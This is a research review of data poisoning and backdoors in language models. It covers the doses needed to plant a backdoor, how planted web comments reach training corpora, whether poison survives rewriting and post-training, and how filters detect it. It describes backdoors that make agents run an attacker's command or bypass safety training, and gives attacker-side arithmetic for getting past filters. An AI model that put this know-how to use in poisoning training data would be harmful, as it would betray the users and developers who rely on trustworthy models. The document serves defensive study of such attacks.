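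Most of these cleaning techniques existed before the tools they defeated. The Glaze developers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. But Hönig and colleagues point out that the update can't protect pictures that somebody has already downloaded.

In a published reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the method seriously weakened version 1 and somewhat weakened version 2.0, but added that it often ruins faces and textured artwork because it removes detail along with the protection. They also rejected the conclusion that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that spam filters and antivirus programs aren't guaranteed to keep working either, and that artists can protect their pictures again when an update comes out.

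I'd

 say the comparison with spam filters is only half right. An updated filter deals with tomorrow's mail, and yesterday's spam does no further harm, but a forger who downloaded a picture last year can still use that copy. The team's argument is stronger where time is concerned. On its website, the Glaze team says the tool is "not a permanent solution", citing the face-recognition study, and hopes it will protect artists until laws catch up. Two years of protection can mean two years of commissions, even if it fails in the third.

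Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, introduced a retroactive defense against Nightshade. They used the publicly available tools to alter pictures themselves, then trained a model on the patterns the tools leave behind. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. LightShed then estimates the alteration and subtracts it from the picture, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, meant the tool as a deterrent, and detection alone would still keep an artist's pictures out of the training data if developers filtered them out, but removing the alteration makes the pictures usable again.

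By 2026 defenders no longer needed samples. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) simply asked general-purpose image models to remove noise from protected pictures. This weakened or removed all six kinds of protection they tried, and newer, larger models generally did it better. One scheme marks pictures so that their owner can trace a model trained on them. Cleaning with an early version of Stable Diffusion cut the tracing rate from 100% to about 15%, and a more recent model cut it to under 2%. The researchers also designed a protection for face photos to withstand this cleaning, but it survived on only 17% of the 17 photos they tried.

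Pleimling and colleagues also found that LightShed did poorly against Mist, another of the artists' tools, even though LightShed's developers had trained a version for Mist. Having samples of an attack evidently doesn't guarantee a good defense.

Some developers of protection tools remain optimistic. *Protego* (2025) presents a face-protection tool that withstood blurring, compression and resizing. The paper concedes that training on protected photos might weaken the tool, but considers this impractical for large search engines because someone would have to label the photos by hand. This argument is weak if the tool is public, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided hand labeling by altering photos that already had labels. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such tools by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that developers still test most of them against opponents who adapt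 little or not at all.

### How far this carries over to language models

The photo tools exploit quirks in how particular models process images, so a company could often defeat them by upgrading its model. Poisoned text needn't depend on such quirks, because any model that learns from text can learn to link a marker with gibberish. A developer therefore can't count on a better model being immune to old poison. But the developer should get better at finding it, by using a newer model to recheck the old corpus and flag documents that earlier filters let through.

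Clean data also helps a language model developer less. A face-recognition system can identify someone from one good photo, however many bad ones surround it, but a million clean documents in the corpus don't prevent a backdoor. The developer has to remove enough of the poisoned documents that the model no longer learns the behavior. If a new filter catches only half of them, the other half may still be enough to create the backdoor.

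Developers also have a harder time telling whether a defense against backdoors has worked. A face-recognition company can check whether its model correctly names a known person in an ordinary photo, but a developer who has filtered out what looks like a backdoor can't run the equivalent test without knowing the trigger.

Because the tools were public, defenders could also generate as many altered photos as they wanted. A secret attacker provides no samples, so the developer has to train its defense on known attacks and hope that it works on the unknown one. In the face-recognition study, a detector trained only on Fawkes photos caught 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained only on LowKey photos caught 44% of those altered by Fawkes at its strongest setting.

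Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could make samples less useful by altering each user's photos in a secret, random way. No existing tool did this, and they expected a model upgrade to defeat one anyway. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for defenders of text models, where upgrading may not help. An attacker who invents a private trigger and writes each document differently already has much of what such a tool would provide.

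Developers can fall back on old data, since a face photo stays useful for a decade or so and most old text does too. But a model trained only on text from before 2024 would have no information about later events. More realistically, developers could use older text in bulk and inspect recent text more strictly. That helps only if the older text is clean, which a developer can't establish from its date alone.

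### The cost of finding a defense late

A face-recognition company loses very little by waiting. If it can't identify somebody this year, it can keep the photos and try again next year. To upgrade, it only has to run its stored photos through a new extractor. Even the adaptive defense took just 500 training steps of 32 photos each. By contrast, a language model developer who wants to remove poison from the pretraining data and retrain from scratch may have to process trillions of tokens. Further training on clean text takes less compute, but it weakens a backdoor only gradually.

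People may use a poisoned model for months before anyone finds a defense. Suppose a developer finishes collecting data three months before release, the model stays in service for six months, and each month there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a defense that exposes the poison. The chance that this happens within five years is 99.8%, so the defender almost always wins in the long run. But the chance that it happens before release is only 27%, and the chance that it happens before the model leaves service is 61%.

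| When somebody finds the defense | Chance |
|---|---|
| Before release | 27% |
| During the six months of service | 34% |
| After the developer has retired the model | 39% |

On average, users are exposed to the undiscovered backdoor for about 3.4 of the six months. Doubling the monthly chance of discovery to 20% would reduce that to 1.9 months and raise the chance of finding the poison before release to 49%. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the real discovery rate, and they leave out repair time. How much the delay matters also depends on the attacker. One who wants to use a backdoor once, during a crisis, may need it to stay hidden for only a few days after release.

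Discovering poisoned documents late still helps the developer's next model. The developer can delete them from the stored corpus before training again, and the attacker has to start over with new ones. The lesson from the photographs applies best here, provided the developer has kept the data and a record of where it came from.

Defending after the fact can't help people who run their own copy of the old model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but one that has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can only ask people to stop using them. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was affected by text that Pliny the Liberator planted in code repositories. Anyone who saved that version still has it, even if DeepSeek has since cleaned its data.

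## How much poison an attack needs and how much reaches the training set

A developer has less to repair if attackers struggle to get enough poison into the corpus. The difficulty depends on how much poison a model must be trained on to learn the attacker's intended behavior, and on how much of the planted text remains in the corpus when training starts. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in separate experiments on different attacks, so their numbers don't combine neatly.

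### How many documents create a backdoor

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. If an attack always needs 0.1%, large corpora protect developers because the attacker has to supply more poison. For JoyAI-LLM Flash, which was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, that would be 20.7 billion tokens.

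Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack needs more poisoned documents as the training corpus grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of their gibberish documents through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

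Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text looks random, and a rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly damaged. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's corpus.

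Anthropic's charts of the training runs show the backdoor emerging in the two larger models after they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. This is consistent with the attack failing in runs that contained only 100.

The pattern held for two other behaviors. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In both experiments, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on.

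The main experiment tested a low-stakes behavior, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without post-training. The largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors, and noted that earlier work had found code backdoors and safety bypasses harder to achieve. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

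### A harmful behavior takes a larger dose

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, went further in both respects. The researchers trained three models with the Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

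The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: text that occurs naturally in some users' own requests, and a rare string that the attacker has to get the agent to read. They ran every test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The table gives the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare string |
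|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more effective. On a single try, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. The researchers justify allowing many tries by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times. That is reasonable for an attacker who would be happy to break into any one of a thousand machines, but the single-try rates are more relevant to an attacker with one chance at one machine.

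Two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained with the same dose of poison, but the attack worked on 24% of prompts in one and 84% in the other. A poisoner who can't rerun the developer's training can't know which result to expect.

A dose of 0.1% is 100 million tokens in this study, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The researchers also tried much smaller doses, mostly with single training runs. The table compares some of their results for the largest model with the results for gibberish.

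| Behavior | Poison tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, before post-training | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked at every model size |
| Gibberish, after post-training | 1 million | 0.001% | Backdoor persisted |
| Malicious command, natural trigger | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% of prompts |
| Malicious command, rare string | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Malicious command, rare string | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% of prompts |
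| Malicious command, natural trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |

The second row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the gibberish attack survived post-training at a hundredth of their usual dose.

The 50,000 tokens in the third row were 250 documents, and 250 documents also failed at the two smaller sizes. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the work by Souly and colleagues, so the failures don't show that 250 documents are too few to poison an agent. The 500,000-token row is a fairer comparison. That much text reliably produces gibberish, but it barely produced a malicious agent, even with 32 tries. The researchers attribute the odd ordering of the 0.8% and 1.4% results to noise.

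The table also has no results for the natural trigger on the largest model between 50,000 and 100 million tokens. The dose needed for a dangerous and dependable backdoor could therefore lie anywhere in this two-thousandfold range. Whether an outsider could realistically supply it depends on where in the range it falls.

### Does the count or the share matter?

Some research does find that the share of poison matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's general quality. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with different shares of poison and compared each with a clean twin on ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the tokens and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow a power law:

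Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If a is 1, cutting the share to a tenth also cuts the damage to a tenth. In the experiments, both C and a changed with model size and how long training had run.

Halder and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a was not a whole number. Training pushes a model's parameters toward a point where its error is as low as possible, like the bottom of a valley. A small share of poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. If the valley is smooth, the error near the bottom increases with the square of the distance, so the damage should grow as ε², and a should be 2.

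To explain the other exponents, they built a simplified model of learning that they could solve exactly. Extreme examples are rare but carry a lot of information, and the learner limits how much any one example can count. The parameter q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. With the best limit, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) if each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, and as ε^(2−2/q) if each has many. With q = 2, those exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison, ε, to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

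The difference arises because a single poisoned example can dominate any feature it affects when clean examples are scarce, whereas plentiful clean examples dilute it.

The same reasoning suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters for a backdoor, although Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success. A marker like the one Souly and colleagues used rarely appears in clean text, so another billion clean tokens contain almost nothing that contradicts the poisoned documents. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the share of poison fell about 22-fold and the backdoor worked just as well. If a were 1 and nothing else changed, the same dilution would have cut the damage to general quality by a factor of 22.

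The two findings are compatible because an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs more poison as the corpus grows, while one who wants a narrow response to a rare trigger may not. The theory is less certain when the share of poison is very small, because Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most attack studies and say the behavior at small ε needs more experiments.

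Opinions are an intermediate case, since clean text also discusses car makers often. But experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters there too, at least before post-training. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute doses can be calculated. A 65-million-parameter model that read about 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted 9.5 percentage points toward the attacker's preferred brand. A 709-million-parameter model that read about 284,000 shifted 11.1 points, although poison made up only a tenth as large a share of its corpus.

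The agent study's results are much less consistent. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned share fell from 0.07% to 0.01% as the models grew, so the results don't fit a rule that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, or a rule that it needs a fixed share. Each figure comes from one training run, which may fully explain the irregular pattern. Still, the results don't support treating 250 documents as the number a backdoor generally needs.

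### Getting planted text into the corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the literature for assuming, without proper justification, that attackers can do the same. It points out that developers often keep their datasets private, clean crawled text thoroughly and supervise the production of post-training data.

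Graf and colleagues answered part of this criticism in July 2026 with HALFLIFE, a method for estimating a planted text's inclusion probability, meaning the chance that it ends up in the final training set. It multiplies the probabilities of the three conditions they set out for getting text into a corpus:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(extracted text contains it) × P(filters keep it)

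Each probability after the first assumes that the text has got that far. They applied the method to public comment sections. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive, 3.4% had comments. The researchers didn't post anything on real websites. Instead, they replaced comments in the stored copies with their own and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of those:

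0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus at that rate. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, so most attempts would end immediately. Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible with automated posting.

They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). That comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

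The estimate of 190,000 is probably too low for this attack. Only about 23% of the pages with comments had forms that accept posts without an account, so an attacker restricted to those would need around 820,000 pages. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may block automated posts in ways their analysis couldn't detect.

A larger problem is that the calculation combines two different attacks. The figure of 250 comes from gibberish documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the 0.13% comes from fluent comments averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 such comments to match the total tokens in the 250 documents, and would have to try over 6 million pages. Filters might also remove gibberish more often than fluent text.

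Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get any of their text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. On this view, learning that 250 documents are enough doesn't help attackers much. The inclusion estimates support the claim that access is the main limit, because more than 99.8% of a commenter's attempts fail. But a low success rate is less of an obstacle when each attempt takes almost no effort.

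The filters rejected pages mostly for reasons unrelated to the planted text, so the 5.5% survival rate doesn't show that they catch poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, the survival rate was only slightly higher, at 7.2%. The filtering still wastes some of the attacker's effort, but a determined attacker can make up for it by planting more text. The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not significantly improve.

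How much poison reaches the training set depends heavily on the route. Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on automatically placed advertisements, which also let outsiders put material on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in stored pages. Web pages usually load ads from elsewhere after the page opens, so the crawler doesn't collect the wording. Their estimates don't cover code repositories, where Pliny the Liberator planted text, or pages that attackers own and can change after someone has reviewed them.

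An attacker who relies on an average inclusion rate can also underestimate the risk of total failure. If a developer removes all comment sections before training, every planted comment is lost, however many there are. Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main text for this reason.

### What rewriting and post-training remove

Some developers now have language models rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish paired with its trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

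When the poison was meant to bypass a model's safety training, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but the triggers survived in only 6.7%. A document that has lost its trigger can't teach the model to give harmful answers when the trigger appears.

If a developer rewrote an entire corpus this way, an attacker planting gibberish would need about 80 times as many documents, while one promoting a brand would need about 1.5 times as many. Rewriting therefore works best against strange-looking documents, which a filter is also most likely to catch. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose this protection.

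Poison that reaches the model still has to survive post-training. He et al. argue that this is harder than attackers might hope, because an attacker controls one stage of training and knows little about the data and methods used later. They expect preference training in particular, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, to dilute what an attacker planted earlier.

Later training does seem to remove backdoors that bypass safety training. Of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, this was the only one that did not persist. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for poison introduced during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 safety examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. But when the researchers used less poison and followed it with preference training on clean data, the backdoor stopped working at all three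 model sizes they tested.

In the agent study, by contrast, clean post-training hardly affected the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, probably because nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger. The preference data consisted of safety examples, which teach a model to respond safely to harmful requests. Such training directly counters a safety-bypass backdoor, but the agent's backdoor responded to ordinary requests. If so, post-training mainly protects the behaviors that developers train directly.

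The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are easier or harder to clean. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples, and found that larger models kept less of the planted opinion. At the 0.1% dose, the shift in opinion fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in a 65-million-parameter model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the agent study, however, the larger models were much more vulnerable after post-training, as the rise from 13% to 93% shows.

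Graf and colleagues looked for a general preference that appears without a trigger, on subjects that ordinary text also covers, while the agent researchers looked for a specific command that clean data never associates with the trigger. The agent researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which would not necessarily help an opinion survive. Their models were also mostly larger than Graf's, so the two trends cover the same model sizes only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

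The decline may not be universal even for opinions, since Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences had a measurable effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The design of the poison can also matter more than the size of the model. A second version of the agent attack, with the same dose and natural trigger, succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model.

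The agent trend may not hold for commercial models, though the researchers expect those to be at least as vulnerable. The researchers used modest post-training, with roughly 144,000 fine-tuning examples and 200 reinforcement learning tasks. They also skipped the intermediate phase in which many developers now train on extra high-quality data. A commercial developer's longer process might remove the backdoor, or a much larger model might retain it better.

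An attacker faces the same uncertainty when deciding how many poisoned documents to plant. Planting far more than the minimum is the safest way to ensure there are enough, but each extra document is another that the developer might find.

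## Finding poisoned documents in a very large corpus

A developer's chance of finding a poisoned document depends on what the filters measure. Most of the filters that developers describe publicly aim to remove junk. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, started with 252.6 billion documents and kept 38.7 billion. A poisoned page that looked typical of the web would have about the same chance of surviving as the average page, 15%.

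### What ordinary cleaning removes

Pipelines order their filters differently, but they usually run the ones that need the least compute first. Many start by excluding a list of web addresses. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), this step removed about 7% of the tokens. Such a list blocks even well-written pages on the listed sites. It can't block anything on other sites, so it does little against poisoned comments on respectable sites, or against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain that existing datasets still include as a source.

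Developers could make finer distinctions than a list of bad sites allows. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls so that newly added comments can be treated as riskier. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* similarly recommends favoring trusted sources over anonymous text. However, favoring them would also give less weight to much of the web's ordinary conversation, which is anonymous.

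*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how incomplete a source list can be. The researchers studied tools that opponents of AI run to spoil training data or waste crawlers' time. One tool, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, while tarpits trap them in endless generated pages. Through Reddit posts, the researchers found three sites whose output Common Crawl had stored in the first half of 2026, totaling 564 distinct documents. Two more sites, which no post had disclosed, accounted for another 4,353. A blocklist compiled from the posts would have missed 88.5% of this material.

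The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method of deduplication, or removing copies. The developers first delete exact copies, then reduce each remaining document to a short fingerprint of its overlapping word sequences. When two documents have similar fingerprints, the developers usually run a slower comparison to check how closely the wording matches before deleting the lower-ranked one. They accept some wrongful deletions to make the process faster.

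Deduplication may reduce 250 copies of an attacker's document to one, but it does much less against text that varies. Common Crawl had stored 179 pages from one homemade tarpit, of which only 55 were distinct. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its stored pages were different. Some repeats also survive because of how developers deduplicate. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) removed duplicates from Common Crawl only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online could enter the corpus several times.

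Rules check features that a program can count, such as a document's length, the share of its characters that are letters, and how often it repeats itself. In *Olmo 3*, these rules removed 76% of the pool. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested such rules on deliberately bad text by rebuilding the pipelines behind three public datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The table gives the share of documents that passed each pipeline.

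| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit pages of titles and links | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Real technical documentation broke that rule even more often. The pipelines rejected the text because of its format, and none removed it for being wrong.

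A public code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost the same share as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary GitHub code. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code before filtering and in 65.2% of the part that survived. In a separate test on tarpit pages, changing one formatting detail raised the share that survived FineWeb's filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

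Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's output changes a model's behavior, so its survival alone isn't a successful attack. But the researchers also tested three published attacks known to affect models. In every comparison, the poisoned samples survived at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of their clean versions, and in some they survived more often.

Quality classifiers can favor poisoned text over real text. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Filtering with this classifier alone would have made Poison Fountain's text nearly four times as common relative to those pages. This is probably because most of the text imitates technical documentation, which such classifiers tend to rate highly.

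### Looking for statistical outliers

A developer can also look for documents that are unusual in some measurable way. The simplest test flags text with high perplexity. This should work well on documents that end in random tokens, but the public pipelines that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined don't include it. When the researchers added such a test, including a rare-word trigger in poisoned movie reviews lowered their survival rate by only 3.4 points.

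Fluent poisoned text can look more normal than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three poisoned datasets, set to flag 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, while flagging examples at random would have caught 5%. In a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 233 for clean examples and 59 for poisoned ones.

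A developer who knew this could reverse the test and remove text with unusually low perplexity. In the two datasets where the filter caught nothing, the reversed score would rank a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one at least nine times in ten. But the reversed test would miss gibberish, and a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell which version to use.

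More elaborate tests represent each example as a point in space and flag points far from the rest. They have trouble when poison is rare. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set several detectors to flag the most suspicious 2%. Most configurations found none of the poison. *GradSentry* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to comparing examples with one another, since a handful of poisoned examples may not form a recognizable group.

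GradSentry instead scores each example separately by its gradient, the change it would make to the model's parameters during training. This makes sense for fine-tuning data, but for a pretraining corpus the developer would have to run a model over every document, which takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on the corpus.

The best evidence that outlier removal has limits comes from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), in which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much damage any attacker could do to a simple classifier after the defender had removed outliers. They assumed that the defender knew the true center of each class of data, which is an unrealistic advantage. On two image datasets, the error stayed at or below 4% even when the attacker added 30% poison, but on movie reviews, 3% poison raised it from 12% to 23%. Positive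 and negative reviews overlapped so much that an attacker could hide harmful examples among normal ones, while the two classes of images were far apart.

In 2018 the same three researchers designed attacks to get past common outlier filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. The outlier filters had stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks took the filters into account. Success against such attacks is therefore poor evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who expects it.

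The spam result transfers only partly to language models. The attacker knew the clean training data, the training method and the test questions, and the classifier was a simple linear one. The dose was also very large by web standards, since 3% of a 20.7-trillion-token corpus is 621 billion tokens. But the attacker was trying to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. A narrow backdoor needs far less poison, so an outlier test has less to find.

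### Asking a language model to judge

Where simpler filters can't understand a document, developers can use a language model to read it, but they have often done this only for a sample. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, a model with 32 billion parameters rated 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity. A developer can then train a much smaller classifier to predict such ratings for the full corpus, but the classifier will only learn to detect what the large model could recognize.

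Using a model to judge every document costs less than one might expect. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a judge with 1 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10²² operations to read 20.7 trillion tokens. If an Nvidia H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 29,000 chip-hours and cost about $86,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A judge with 8 billion parameters would cost about $690,000, and one with 32 billion about $2.8 million.

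These estimates assume the judge returns only a score, because writing out its reasons would take much more computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 1-billion-parameter judge would add only about 0.3% to the computation needed to train a model that uses 100 billion parameters on every token.

Accuracy is the larger problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as human reviewers for finding the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language model judge also did poorly on the 100 poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary, relevant training data.

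*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that even filters given a full description of the attack caught at most about 6% of the poisoned samples, and that the poisoning still affected the trained model after filtering. This is the strongest result against filtering, because better information about the attacker would not have helped.

It applies mainly to post-training, though. In the main experiments, all of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and further tests suggested that success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned samples. A data supplier could provide a large share of a fine-tuning set, but someone posting comments on the web could not contribute a large share of a pretraining corpus. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits of the trained model, which don't depend on spotting individual samples.

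### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose an attacker needs n poisoned documents in the final corpus and the filter has recall r, the share of poisoned documents it catches. On average, the attacker has to supply

n / (1 − r)

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. To get that many past a filter, an attacker would have to post 2,500 if the filter has 90% recall and 25,000 if it has 99%. Each additional nine in the recall multiplies the number by ten. This may not be hard for an attacker who can post automatically, which is why *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need nearly perfect recall.

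The formula treats each document as a separate draw, so it can overestimate or underestimate how many documents an attacker needs. A filter that catches every document in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth has an average recall of 90%. The nine failed attacks would still fail with ten times as many documents, and the tenth attacker needs only the original 250. This is roughly the situation for an attacker who reuses one template, while the formula fits better when the attacker varies the documents.

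False alarms make it hard for a defender to find poisoned documents in a very large corpus. If an attacker plants 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 44,000 would be poisoned.

People can't usefully review that many flagged documents. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would come across a poisoned document about once every 93 working days, and might well fail to recognize it. Checking every flag would take about 83 years of full-time work. *Olmo 3*'s filtered web pool has 38.7 billion documents, which would make the job nearly 39 times as large.

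But the developer doesn't have to review the flagged documents. Deleting them all removes 90% of the poison and 1% of the corpus, which is small compared with the 85% that *Olmo 3*'s pipeline had already discarded. The main risk is that the false alarms may not be spread evenly. The rule that removed so much real technical documentation shows that a filter can do little harm overall and still nearly eliminate one kind of useful text.

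An attacker who supplies extra poisoned documents to get past the filter also raises the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. The table assumes the same billion clean documents and 1% false positive rate, and an attacker who supplies just enough poisoned documents for 250 to survive the filter.

| Recall | Documents supplied | Documents caught | Poison among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
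| 90% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 24,750 | 1 in 400 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 249,750 | 1 in 41 |

At the highest recall, a person checking a few hundred randomly chosen flagged documents would probably find several poisoned ones. If those shared a trigger, the developer could search the corpus for it and also remove the 250 poisoned documents that were not flagged.

A second filter can also make human review practical. Suppose the attacker planted 250 documents and the developer runs another test on the 10 million flagged documents, again with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, about 100,000 clean documents and 202 poisoned ones remain, which one person could check in less than a year. The developer could still delete all 10 million and use the smaller set only to learn what the attack looks like. However, the assumption of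 unrelated mistakes is hard to meet, because most of the filters described above are weak against fluent text that looks normal.

### Where filtering works

Filters work well when the poison has to contain something conspicuous. Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on an existing backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. A simple comparison of word frequencies caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones, and a language model judge also caught every poisoned sample. An attacker can choose a less conspicuous trigger, but these filters still rule out the easiest kind of attack.

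Developers can also remove an entire subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of them. This simple search cleared 91.58% of the documents. In the stricter version, they deleted the other 8.42%. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

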